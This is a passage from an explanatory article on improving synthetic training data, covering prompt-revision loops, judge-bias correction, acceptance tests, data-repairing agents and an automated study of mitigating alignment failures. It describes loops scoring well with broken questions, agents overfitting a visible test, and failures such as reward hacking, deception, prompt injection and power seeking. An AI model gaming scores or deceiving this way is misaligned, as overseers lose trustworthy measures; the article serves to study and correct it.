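| Add quantities that depend on one another and calculations in several steps | An optional difficulty criterion that called for linked quantities |
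| Include things that often cause mistakes, such as "ambiguous references" and fractional parts | The criterion that the student should get the answer wrong |
| Keep the problem clear and fair, with explicit units | The guardrail on clarity |
| Make it at most 50% longer | The guardrail on length |
| Check that it can be solved, and return only the problem with one question at the end | Probably faults in earlier batches |

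Some of the loop's apparent discoveries were therefore already in the criteria that people wrote. Yeo and colleagues used four versions of the difficulty criterion to get four different prompts, and wording from those versions reappears in several of the results.

An example from the word-problem version shows the intended effect, which is a harder problem with a single clear answer. In the original, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 48 + 24 = 72. In the revised problem, each friend buys one or two clips, and the number who buy two equals two-thirds of the clips sold in May. If *b* friends buy two clips, April's sales are 48 + *b* and May's are half of that, so *b* is a third of April's sales. Therefore *b* is 24 and the total is 72 + 36 = 108.

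But the second requirement in the table conflicts with the third, because a generator can't include ambiguous references and keep the problem unambiguous. Only the ambiguity raises the student's error rate.

### What the revised prompts gained

The team used each method to generate 6,000 problems from 1,500 originals, then trained the students by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

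| Student and algorithm | Word problems, fixed prompt | Word problems, revised prompts | SymPy, fixed prompt | SymPy, revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, PPO | 53.0% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 54.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 53.3% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 54.7% |
| 3B, PPO | 62.2% | 63.1% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.4% | 62.6% | 62.0% | 64.4% |

Revising the prompt added 1.2 to 2.4 points when SymPy calculated the answers. When GPT-5-mini edited word problems directly, it helped in two cases and hurt in two, with almost no effect on average. This fits the idea that a loop that revises prompts based on mistakes needs answers from an independent source. However, the two versions also differ in variety, because direct edits tended to keep the original characters and story while the SymPy version invented new ones.

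The gains are also small for tests of this size. One of the seven tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer on it raises the average by almost half a point. Without AIME24, the gains from revising the SymPy prompt range from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

The smaller student's average rose from 53.9% after one round of the whole process to 56.3% after three. It also rose with the fixed SymPy prompt, from 52.5% to 54.3% over the same rounds, so most of the increase probably came from having more data.

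### When broken questions score well

An automatic loop changes the generator to raise whatever score it is given. If that score is the student's error rate, a question can score well because it is hard, because it is ambiguous, or because its answer key is wrong.

Suppose a student gets 40% of sound questions wrong and is marked wrong on 95% of flawed ones. If a prompt produces 10% flawed questions, the error rate is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40%, or 45.5%. An edit that raises the flawed share to 30% raises the error rate to 56.5%. The loop would keep this edit, even though the sound questions are no harder than before. Flawed questions would rise from about a fifth to about half of the questions marked wrong. The edit would also pass a check on a validation batch, because the new prompt would produce flawed questions there too.

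If an independent check removed every flawed question before scoring, both prompts would score 40% and the edit would bring no benefit. The check has to happen inside the loop, because filtering the final dataset removes some bad questions only after the loop has chosen a prompt that produces them. Yeo and colleagues filtered their final data by having GPT-5-mini check the answers. This improved results by 1 to 1.5 points on the full dataset but worsened them when only about 100 original problems were used. GPT-5-mini had also written the problems, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

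One of the printed word problems is ambiguous in this way. A sea monster eats three ships carrying a total of 847 people. Each ship is meant to carry twice as many people as the one before, but 17 passengers miss the second voyage and 3 extra people join the third. The published equation doubles the *intended* number each time, which puts 123 people on the first ship. A reader could just as well double the number actually on board the second ship, which gives about 127.9. A capable student might reject the second reading because it doesn't give a whole number, but a student that accepts it has misread a badly worded problem rather than failed at algebra.

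Exact answers don't fully solve the problem. In one of the printed SymPy examples, two tanks have capacities that add up to 48 litres and multiply to 512, so they hold 32 and 16 litres. The question asks how much the larger tank contains after someone pours in half the contents of the smaller one. SymPy's equations give 32 + 8 = 40 litres, but the tank can hold only 32. The algebra is correct, and the mistake came from turning the equations into a story. These two examples can't show how common such faults are, but they show the need to check the question as the student will read it, as well as the answer.

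### Feedback from good examples

A loop that learns from failures depends on a critic that detects them. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took its feedback from good examples instead. It started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instruction-response pairs. For each pair, a language model described what made the instruction and the response good and what could be better.

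GPT-4o mini used the notes on the instruction to write new instructions, some on related subjects and some requiring similar skills. It then answered each new instruction and revised its answer using the notes on the original response, ignoring any that didn't apply. In the grammar dataset, the notes on a good reason might record that it names the rule and gives the corrected sentence. The generator would then revise new reasons to do the same.

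The usual alternative is sample-level feedback, where a model criticises each new response separately. Mehri and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The scores are win rates against older GPT-4 models, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for response length.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.9% | 21.3% |
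| The LIMA examples | 32.5% | 29.2% |
| 10,000 new pairs, using notes on LIMA instructions | 39.0% | 29.8% |
| The same method, with feedback on each new response | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| The same method, with notes on LIMA responses | 44.0% | 35.9% |

The last two rows differ by one point on AlpacaEval, which is less than the standard error of about 1.7 points. The evidence for the reference notes therefore comes mainly from the five-point gain on Arena-Hard. Both rows also use notes on the LIMA instructions, so the comparison covers only how the responses were revised.

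Notes on references take less work, because 1,000 sets of notes serve 10,000 new items. But reuse also turns a mistake in one set into a small systematic error, repeated in about ten items. Whoever writes the notes hasn't seen the new responses, so they can't point out a habit such as opening every reason with "Remember that". The notes are therefore more useful for raising general quality than for removing a known fault, which requires feedback on the generator's actual output.

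### Training the generator on a reward

The developer can also train the generator's weights instead of changing its prompt. In *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the generator writes questions for on-policy distillation, a form of training that needs no answer key. The student model answers a question, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

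A question is useful for this purpose if it leads the student to places where the teacher disagrees in a way the student can learn from. Sun and colleagues measure two things at each position *t* in the student's answer. The disagreement δ<sub>t</sub> measures how far the two models' probabilities differ over the tokens that either considers likely. The compatibility ω<sub>t</sub> is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's 16 most likely tokens. For an answer of *L* tokens, the reward is

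$$R=\frac{P_{\text{len}}\,P_{\text{div}}}{\sqrt L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega_t$$

where δ<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed scale, set so that only about 5% of the disagreements measured before training exceed it.

If the disagreement at one position is 80% of δ<sub>ref</sub> and the compatibility is 0.9, the position contributes 0.72. If the disagreement is at its maximum but the compatibility is only 0.1, because the teacher gives high probability to tokens that the student is very unlikely to generate, the position contributes 0.1.

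The rest of the formula limits two easy ways to raise the reward: drawing out longer answers and repeating similar questions. Because the formula divides by √*L*, a question that draws out an answer four times as long can score only twice as much, rather than four times as much. *P*<sub>len</sub> cuts the score by up to another 30% as the answer approaches the length limit. *P*<sub>div</sub> lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. If half of the 64 questions in a batch are near-copies, each of those loses half its reward.

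The generator starts as a copy of the student. Over 60 steps, reinforcement learning makes high-reward questions more likely, while the student and teacher used for scoring stay fixed. The trained generator then writes 20,000 questions, and filters remove duplicates and malformed items. The original student trains on the rest.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, six programming tests and three sets of customer-service tasks for AI agents.

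| Questions used for distillation | Qwen3 1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3 4B, programming, 4B teacher | Qwen3 4B, programming, 30B teacher | Qwen3 4B, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 25.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 14.4% |
| Written by the untrained generator | 41.1% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 37.3% |
| Real questions | 43.0% | 34.5% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| The 20% of real questions with the most disagreement | 44.1% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 40.9% |
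| Written by the trained generator | 46.2% | 39.6% | 35.7% | 41.9% |
| Teacher's own score | 48.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 43.3% |

The trained generator also did better than Evol-Instruct, an earlier method that makes questions harder with fixed prompts. Evol-Instruct reached 42.1% in mathematics and 34.0% in programming with the 4B teacher. Training the generator worked better than having the teacher write the questions in the one programming pair that the team tested.

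The lead in mathematics is less secure than it looks, because Sun and colleagues chose which saved version of each student to report by its score on AMC23, one of the six tests. Without AMC23, the lead over the real questions with the most disagreement shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.9. For programming, they chose the version by its LiveCodeBench score, and excluding that test barely changes the result with the 4B teacher.

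To test the reward separately from the generator, the team trained the student for one step on each of 1,500 real questions and measured how much closer it moved to the teacher on other questions. Disagreement correlated with this improvement at 0.73, falling to 0.39 after accounting for answer length, the student's success rate and its uncertainty. The team also sorted real questions into five groups by score and trained students on each group. Average accuracy rose from 41.1% with the lowest-scoring group to 43.5% with the second highest, then slipped to 43.1% with the highest. A generator may therefore gain little from raising the score beyond a certain point.

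This reward does not depend on whether a question is sound. A flawed question probably does less harm in distillation, where the student learns how the teacher responds, than in reinforcement learning with an answer key, where a wrong key rewards a wrong answer. If the teacher points out that information is missing, the student can learn to do that too. But if the teacher accepts a false premise, the student learns to accept it, and the question still earns a high reward as long as the two models would continue differently. A developer who wants sound questions would have to add a separate check to the reward.

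The reward also depends on the student and teacher, so the questions may become less useful as the student improves. Sun and colleagues retrained the generator twice against the updated student, using the programming pair with the 30B teacher. The average score on three of the tests rose from 40.5% after the first round to 40.8% after the second and 41.0% after the third, although they reported the best saved version from each round.

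## Testing whether a correction worked

A better score on the measure that guided a correction is weak evidence, since an automatic loop can raise its own score with broken questions. A separate acceptance test has four steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Generate fresh items with the corrected prompt, or take repaired items that nobody read while making the repair, and measure how common the fault is.
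2. Compare these items with a batch of the old data to see whether any other fault has become more common.
3. Train one group of students on the old data and another on the new data, with everything else fixed.
4. Give both groups held-out tests of the targeted behaviour, the rest of the task, and abilities that the correction should have left alone.

The developer should decide what counts as passing before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to count any improvement as a success. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did this when correcting three faults left by fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. About 24% of answers lacked the requested format, 3.5% leaked into the reasoning, and the models followed an instruction to think in English less than half the time. Reinforcement learning cut the first fault to 2.5% and removed the second,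 while a control trained on random rewards showed no such change. The rate at which models followed the English instruction rose by 9.1 points but missed the target set beforehand.

### Correcting a biased judge with a few human labels

A text search can count a banned phrase exactly, but someone has to read a reason to decide whether it would help a learner. People can label a few hundred items. A judge can score all of them, but its errors may lean in one direction. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by adding the judge's average over all *N* items to the average difference between human and judge on *n* labelled items:

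$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{judge}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\text{human}_j-\text{judge}_j)$$

Suppose the judge flags 6% of 10,000 items, and people label a random 400 of them:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| People flag | 20 | 16 |
| People pass | 4 | 360 |

The judge misses a fault in 4% of the labelled items and wrongly flags 1%, so the correction is 3 points and the estimate is 9%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which for these figures is

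$$\frac{0.06\times0.94}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.04+0.01-0.03^2}{400}\approx0.000128$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this, or 2.2 points. The 400 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 9%, but with a margin of 2.8 points. Matching the combined estimate's margin with human labels alone would take about 640 of them. Nearly all the uncertainty in the combined estimate comes from the second term, so having the judge score a million items would hardly help.

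Even this margin is wide for an acceptance test. If the old and new batches each have a margin of 2.2 points, the margin for the difference between them is about 3.1 points, so a fall from 9% to 6% could be due to chance.

An older correction uses the judge's error rates directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops it for language models, with confidence intervals and a rule for choosing which items people label. In the example, this correction also gives 9%, but its margin of about 3.3 points is wider than the margin without using the judge. But a developer can reuse the error rates on later batches without new labels, as long as those rates stay the same.

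A correction can make a comparison between two models less accurate if it assumes the judge has the same error rates on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, because the judge was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers.

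A prompt edit can also change a judge's error rates. Suppose an edit removes mainly the faults that the judge detects, so that the fault rate the judge reports falls from 6% to 2% while the true rate falls only from 9% to 8%. Adding the old correction of 3 points would give an estimate of 5%, a drop of 4 points when the true drop was 1. People therefore need to label a sample from each batch.

A judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a revised prompt made a model's feedback shorter and better, but the judge favoured long answers. The judge's scores showed no difference between the prompts, although its agreement with human labels was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correcting the scores with 15 labelled items per prompt showed a gain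 of 1.4 points out of 25, close to the 1.5 built into the data. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected judge scores led to false findings most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge's scores contain little random noise, so a difference caused by bias is more likely to be mistaken for a real one.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. Those figures suit average scores better than rare faults, since 30 items would contain, on average, fewer than three examples of a fault that affects 9% of items. The developer shouldn't tune the judge on the labelled items, even by adjusting its prompt after seeing where it disagrees with the human labels, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is.

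### What the correction needs from the sample

Researchers have tested such corrections on simulated survey answers, where the true human average is known. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), language models answered three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. The researchers produced the answers in four ways, and the mean error from the true average across the questions ranged from 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting the estimates with 100 human answers reduced the mean error to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

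Most of that improvement came from the 100 people's answers. The correction used a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the model's answers less weight when they predict human answers poorly, and the average weights were 0.05 to 0.3. Adding the model's answers improved precision about as much as collecting 1% to 7% more human answers would have. With full weight on the model's answers, the estimates were less precise than those based on the human answers alone.

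The correction also applied to the whole population rather than to each group within it. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Similarly, a corrected fault rate could be accurate for a whole dataset but badly wrong for one topic, so a topic that matters needs its own labels.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of all the items being studied. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested a related method with a weaker requirement. The chance of having a human answer may depend on recorded facts, such as age, but among people with the same recorded facts it must not depend on the answer. Everyone must also have some chance of answering. They took surveys in which every human answer had a simulated counterpart, hid some of the human answers, and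 tried to recover the true average. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 95% to 97% of the time when the hiding met these conditions, but at most 4% of the time when it depended on the answers themselves.

A developer can meet the stricter requirement by having a program pick the items, as long as the reviewers label every one. If the reviewers skipped half the faulty items as too hard to judge, a true fault rate of 9% would be 4.7% in their labels, and the corrected estimate would also be too low.

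### Planted errors

A detector's recall is the share of all faults that it finds, which is hard to measure when nobody knows where the faults are. One solution is for the developer to insert known faults into clean items, hide which items were changed, and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 180 of 200, its recall on those faults is 90%, give or take about 4 points.

Yu and Luo (2026), in *CaDO*, used planted errors to test a repair system for questions about cause and effect. They changed labels, numbers in the questions, the direction of the questions, and the reasoning, and inserted wrong solutions written by a weaker model. Because they knew the correct version of every item, they could also count the new errors each repair method introduced. On one dataset, a language model judge changed 77 correct labels to wrong ones. Their system, which computes answers with a causal inference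 program, made this mistake 6 times. *AutoDataBench* (2026) likewise planted errors in 42% of a pool of tool-use examples but kept its evaluation examples clean.

A detector's recall on planted faults may overstate its recall on natural ones. The person who writes the planting rules often has the same faults in mind as the person who built the detector. A planted fault can also contradict the text around it, such as a number that no longer matches the next sentence, whereas a generator's own mistake usually comes with text that supports it. A judge may also overlook the same kinds of errors as the generator, such as comma splices, but would have no particular trouble spotting a verdict that a program had flipped.

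In the 400 labelled items, the judge caught 20 of the 36 faults that people found, a recall of 56% with a margin of error of about 16 points. Planted errors might give a recall of 90% with a much smaller margin, but the less precise estimate from the labelled items is the relevant one. If the judge correctly flags 500 faults, the total is about 560 at 90% recall but about 900 at 56%.

Data assumed to be clean may contain errors. Yu and Luo report that 2,766 of the 8,532 written explanations in one of their source datasets already contained an arithmetic line that was off by more than 0.05. Unless someone checks the data for these errors, a detector that correctly flags one will seem to have raised a false alarm.

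### Comparing students trained on the old and new data

Making a fault rarer in the data does not always make it rarer in the students, the models trained on that data. Testing a correction therefore requires comparing students trained on the old data with students trained on the corrected data. Both groups need the same base model, training settings and amount of text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that changing the amount of synthetic text was enough to change a model's behaviour. So if a correction deleted a fifth of the items, the fair comparison is with the old dataset with a random fifth removed.

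Training one student per dataset is rarely enough, because the same data can produce noticeably different students depending on the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training items. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had already built several new datasets in response to score differences smaller than that 7.7-point range.

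The standard deviation σ of those three scores is 4.4 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two datasets at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n=2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs for each dataset. The table applies this formula to σ = 4.4, to the 2.9 points that Yu and Luo report for a 4-billion-parameter model, and to a more stable test.

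| True difference | σ = 4.4 | σ = 2.9 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 5 points | 17 runs | 8 runs | 1 run |
| 2 points | 102 runs | 45 runs | 6 runs |

The smallest entries are too optimistic because the formula treats σ as known, when it can't be estimated from a single run and three runs give only a rough estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution, a σ of 4.4 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 2 to 28. σ also differs greatly between tests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to a σ of 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another.

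Measuring the fault directly can take far fewer runs than measuring its effect on a general score. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three Greek runs, but the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek in all three. For the grammar dataset, the correction is likely to change the share of comma splices the student accepts much more than the student's overall accuracy, so a few runs might be enough to show whether it worked.

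### Held-out tests

As with a test student, the questions should come from a source other than the generator. For the grammar dataset, one test would use comma splices from real writing, a second would cover the other kinds of mistake, and a third would cover general abilities such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The third test is important because a correction can have large side effects. For example, steering against hallucination had a large effect on refusals.

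A small or noisy test can miss a real loss, so a result of "no significant change" on the third test isn't enough to accept the correction. The developer should set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 2 points, and accept the correction only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss. With that limit, an interval from −5 to +3 is inconclusive because it includes both acceptable and unacceptable results.

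A held-out test becomes less reliable as a developer repeatedly uses its results to tune a correction. Suppose a developer tries 20 corrections that all do nothing, and chance moves each student's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above the average, and this lead will disappear when the developer retrains and uses new questions. The same happens more slowly when someone reads the test results after every round and edits the prompt in response. A developer can use one test during development and keep another for the final decision. If the correction fails the final test and the developer uses those results to edit it again, the next decision needs new questions.

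### When to stop

The developer can accept a correction when four conditions are met. The upper end of the confidence interval for the fault's rate is below the specification's limit, and no other fault exceeds its own limit. The students have improved on the targeted behaviour by more than the variation between runs, and tests have ruled out an unacceptable loss elsewhere. For a fault that people recognise reliably, finding none in 300 random items puts the upper end of the interval at about 1%.

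If the correction fails, another round is worthwhile only if the remaining budget is large enough to detect the improvement still needed. For example, showing that an edit lowered a fault's rate from 1.5% to 1% would take about 10,000 human labels per batch, or more than 170 hours of reading at one minute per label. If the budget is too small and no exact rule can count the fault, the developer should stop editing and either remove the affected kind of item or record the fault as a known limitation of the dataset.

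## Agents that diagnose and repair training data

A language model that can read files, run code and start training runs can attempt the whole repair cycle. Such an agent inspects the data, forms a hypothesis about what is wrong, changes the data, trains a student, checks the student's score and repeats the process. With the grammar dataset, it might find that the student marks most comma splices as correct, search the data for similar sentences labelled "correct", relabel them and check whether the next student improves. A prompt-revision loop changes only the generator's instructions, whereas an agent can also write programs that delete, relabel or rewrite existing items.

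### Seven kinds of planted error

In *AutoDataBench*, the researchers damaged a dataset themselves and kept the student and its training fixed, so only the agent's changes to the data could affect the score. The dataset teaches function calling. The student reads a request and a list of available functions, then writes the right call. For "What will the weather be in Oslo for the next three days?", the call might be get_weather(city="Oslo", days=3). A program applied seven kinds of damage at random, illustrated here with that call:

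| Damage | Effect on the weather example | Times applied |
|---|---|---|
| Number or true/false value turned into text | days="3" | 1,516 |
| Argument removed | No city | 4,139 |
| Argument added from another function | An extra currency="EUR" | 2,617 |
| Function replaced with a similar one | get_tides instead of get_weather | 3,132 |
| Value replaced with another of the same type | city="Lima" | 4,140 |
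| Function description made inconsistent with the call | The description lists days as text | 1,910 |
| Request replaced with another for the same function | The user asks about Cairo | 4,263 |

Of the 40,001 examples, 16,877 had at least one error. A program can find some of these errors by comparing the function call with the function's description. It can't find the wrong city this way, because "Lima" is a valid city, so the agent has to compare the call with the request.

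The researchers did not tell the agents what the damage was. Each agent had one GPU for 24 hours and at most 20 rounds of training and testing. It could submit up to 16,000 examples per round and 160,000 in total. It wasn't allowed to go through the dataset example by example, so it had to write code or use two small models for bulk work. After each round it received the student's score on 2,000 undamaged examples. The researchers then took the student with the best score and tested it on BFCL, a public function-calling benchmark whose results the agent never saw. They ran seven language models as agents, three times each.

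| Training data | Visible test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 random examples from the damaged data | 70.45 | 55.18 |
| Repaired by agents (range of the seven averages) | 80.82–81.98 | 57.26–59.44 |
| 16,000 examples from the data before the damage | 81.65 | 60.23 |

On the visible test, the agents closed 93% to 103% of the gap between damaged and clean data. On the hidden test, they closed 41% to 84%. One reason for the difference is that each agent's result was its best of about ten rounds on the visible test. That test also gives equal weight to five categories of request, and an agent could adjust its mix of examples to suit it. The clean reference kept the categories in their original proportions. Matching the reference therefore doesn't show that an agent found all the errors. The reference also comes from a single run.

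The scores measure the student's performance, not the share of damaged examples that each agent found. The pool still contained about 23,000 undamaged examples, so an agent that could identify them did not need to repair anything. Some agents still made careful repairs. GLM-5.2 found that wrong arguments were the student's main weakness and converted numbers stored as text back into numbers. It left non-numeric identifiers alone, even where the function descriptions were inconsistent about their type.

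### Gains that did not transfer

In a second *AutoDataBench* task, which had no planted errors, the agents organised training data for a search model. They chose up to 600,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages from about 818,000. They also had to find hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant to a query but aren't. The scores measure how highly the trained model ranks relevant passages.

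| Training data | Visible test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, no hard negatives | 34.38 | 31.13 |
| Organised by agents (range of the seven averages) | 36.22–40.46 | 26.15–30.18 |
| Organised by a human expert | 40.62 | 34.76 |

All seven agents' averages beat the random baseline on the visible test but fell below it on the hidden test. Only three of the 21 individual runs beat the baseline on the hidden test. That baseline is a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain why all seven averages fell below it, one of them by five points. The expert's data improved both scores, so reorganising the data doesn't have to hurt performance on other tests.

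GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score on the visible test and the lowest on the hidden one. It also used the most rounds, between 15 and 19 per run, as one would expect if repeated feedback led it to overfit the visible test, though three runs of one model are too few to establish this. Even so, a developer who saw only the visible scores would have chosen the agent whose data transferred worst.

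The harm did not extend to a third task, where agents wrote questions and answers to teach recent facts to a model trained only on text published before 1931. The model answered 39.1% of questions about later facts correctly before this additional training, and averaged between 48.4% and 60.6% afterward, depending on the agent. On a hidden test of older knowledge, it scored 47.8% before the training and averaged between 47.2% and 50.4% afterward.

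The researchers also tested whether agents understand the effects of their changes. In separate runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-3 had to predict the student's score before each training run after the first. On the search task, GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions were off by an average of 0.64 points and Kimi-3's by 1.55. This is weak evidence of understanding, because successive scores are often close, so repeating the last score might be nearly as accurate. In four of the six prediction runs, the best score was lower than the average for ordinary runs.

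### What agents try between rounds

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' choices as well as their scores. In their benchmark, Curation-Bench, the agent's main task is to select 10,000 of 665,000 examples to train a model that answers questions about images. After ten rounds, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had a best score of 33.7, averaged over three sessions. Random selection averaged 31.9, and two published selection methods scored 33.3 and 33.2. The model scored 37.1 when trained on all the data and 28.8 with no training.

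The agents ran the loop reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 rounds, but their searches were narrow. In one Claude Code session, only the first two of ten rounds introduced a new kind of strategy. Most of the others changed how many examples came from each source. The best score rose from 33.63 in the sixth round to 33.70 in the eighth and 33.74 in the tenth. Scores for random selections had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the last two gains could easily be due to chance, but the agent kept both changes.

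Requiring the agents to cite, implement and adapt a published method in every round broadened their search, but giving them a list of strategies or summaries of research papers didn't. Under the strictest version of this rule, an agent combined two ideas by selecting examples on which a model had a high loss, since the model may learn the most from these, and filtering out those that looked like noise. The result beat the published methods with a tenth as much data.

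Average results kept improving in sessions of up to 50 rounds, but some of that improvement must come from picking the best score from a larger number of noisy ones.

The same narrow search could cause an agent to miss systematic errors when repairing data. An agent that gains a point by deleting suspicious items might spend its remaining rounds adjusting the cut-off for deletion and never find that the data on a whole topic is wrong.

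### Writing data to correct one behaviour

Some agents start from a fault in a trained model and write new data to correct it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that needs only one example of the unwanted behaviour. It works in five steps:

1. Describe what about the query led to the bad response. This description is the first hypothesis, and it defines a category of queries that should cause the same fault.
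2. Propose further hypotheses, each at most two changes in topic or structure away from an earlier one. The agent takes into account how often queries from the earlier categories caused the fault.
3. Write 20 harmful queries for each hypothesis, then make 20 benign ones by replacing the harmful element.
4. Set aside some of the most unusual hypotheses for a final test, and divide the queries from the rest between training and validation.
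5. Fine-tune the model repeatedly, adjusting the training settings, the weight of each hypothesis and the share of ordinary training data.

For flattery, the harmful queries are mostly conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer. In the benign queries, the assistant's first answer was wrong and the user is right to object. These teach the model when to change its mind. Training only on the harmful queries could teach it never to do so, much as Google DeepMind's examples taught a model to ask for clarification all the time.

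The weights matter because the agent has three goals that can conflict. It tries to bring the model's failure rate below 5%, limit the model's drop on general ability tests to 1%, and keep the model from becoming too defensive on benign queries. If the model starts rejecting valid corrections, for example, the agent can give the benign conversations more weight in the next round.

With Qwen 2.5 7B, the agent reduced flattery to 5.3% on the hypotheses it had set aside, and the model was too defensive on 1.1% of benign queries. On an existing flattery benchmark, the rate fell only from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests measure flattery differently, but the gap between the results suggests that an agent's own test questions can make a fix look more complete than it is. The score on a political neutrality benchmark rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Two general ability tests showed no significant loss in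 either case.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method against jailbreaks that combine several tricks for getting around a model's refusals. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that produced the worst responses, and rewrote those responses. The trained model still failed on 12.7% of the final test. Zhang and colleagues credit A3's better results to its adaptive choice of hypotheses and its weighting, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

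The method worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, which lost general abilities easily. To prevent this, the agent devoted 85% of the training data to ordinary examples, and flattery fell by only a little over 2 percentage points. When the researchers reused the settings from their random data mixes on Qwen, Llama's score on one knowledge test dropped from 46% to 12%. Corrective data may therefore need a different mix for each student model.

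### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a broader trial by Anthropic. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, could choose the training method as well as the data, so the results don't measure data repair alone. Experiments that restricted one or the other suggested that the training objective mattered more than the data.

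For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each attempt, an agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. Before training, the agent had to write down its method, and a monitor checked the code. The monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. About three quarters of the methods used text that the small model had generated.

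The score for each test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closes:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. The best methods closed the following shares:

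| Failure | Gap closed | Failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Privacy violation | 57% |
| Deception | 82% | Power seeking | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Hallucination | 40% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Social bias | 60% | Sycophancy (flattery) | 26% |

Reward hacking here means exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. Prompt injection means obeying an instruction hidden in text that the model was only supposed to process.

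For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents hadn't seen. Some of these benchmarks are more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection uses a new setting in which the model operates tools, while the one for power seeking uses more games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. The researchers also used the held-out scores to choose which methods to test further, so Petri's automated audits, which played no part in that choice, are better evidence. On those audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure, and the gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Optimising a single benchmark, however, didn't produce a fix that generalised.

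Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the appendix to the full report shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the capability check because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the fixes had no real effect on instruction following and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand trials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

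### The comparison with 28 researchers

The same study collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a proposal for one of seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

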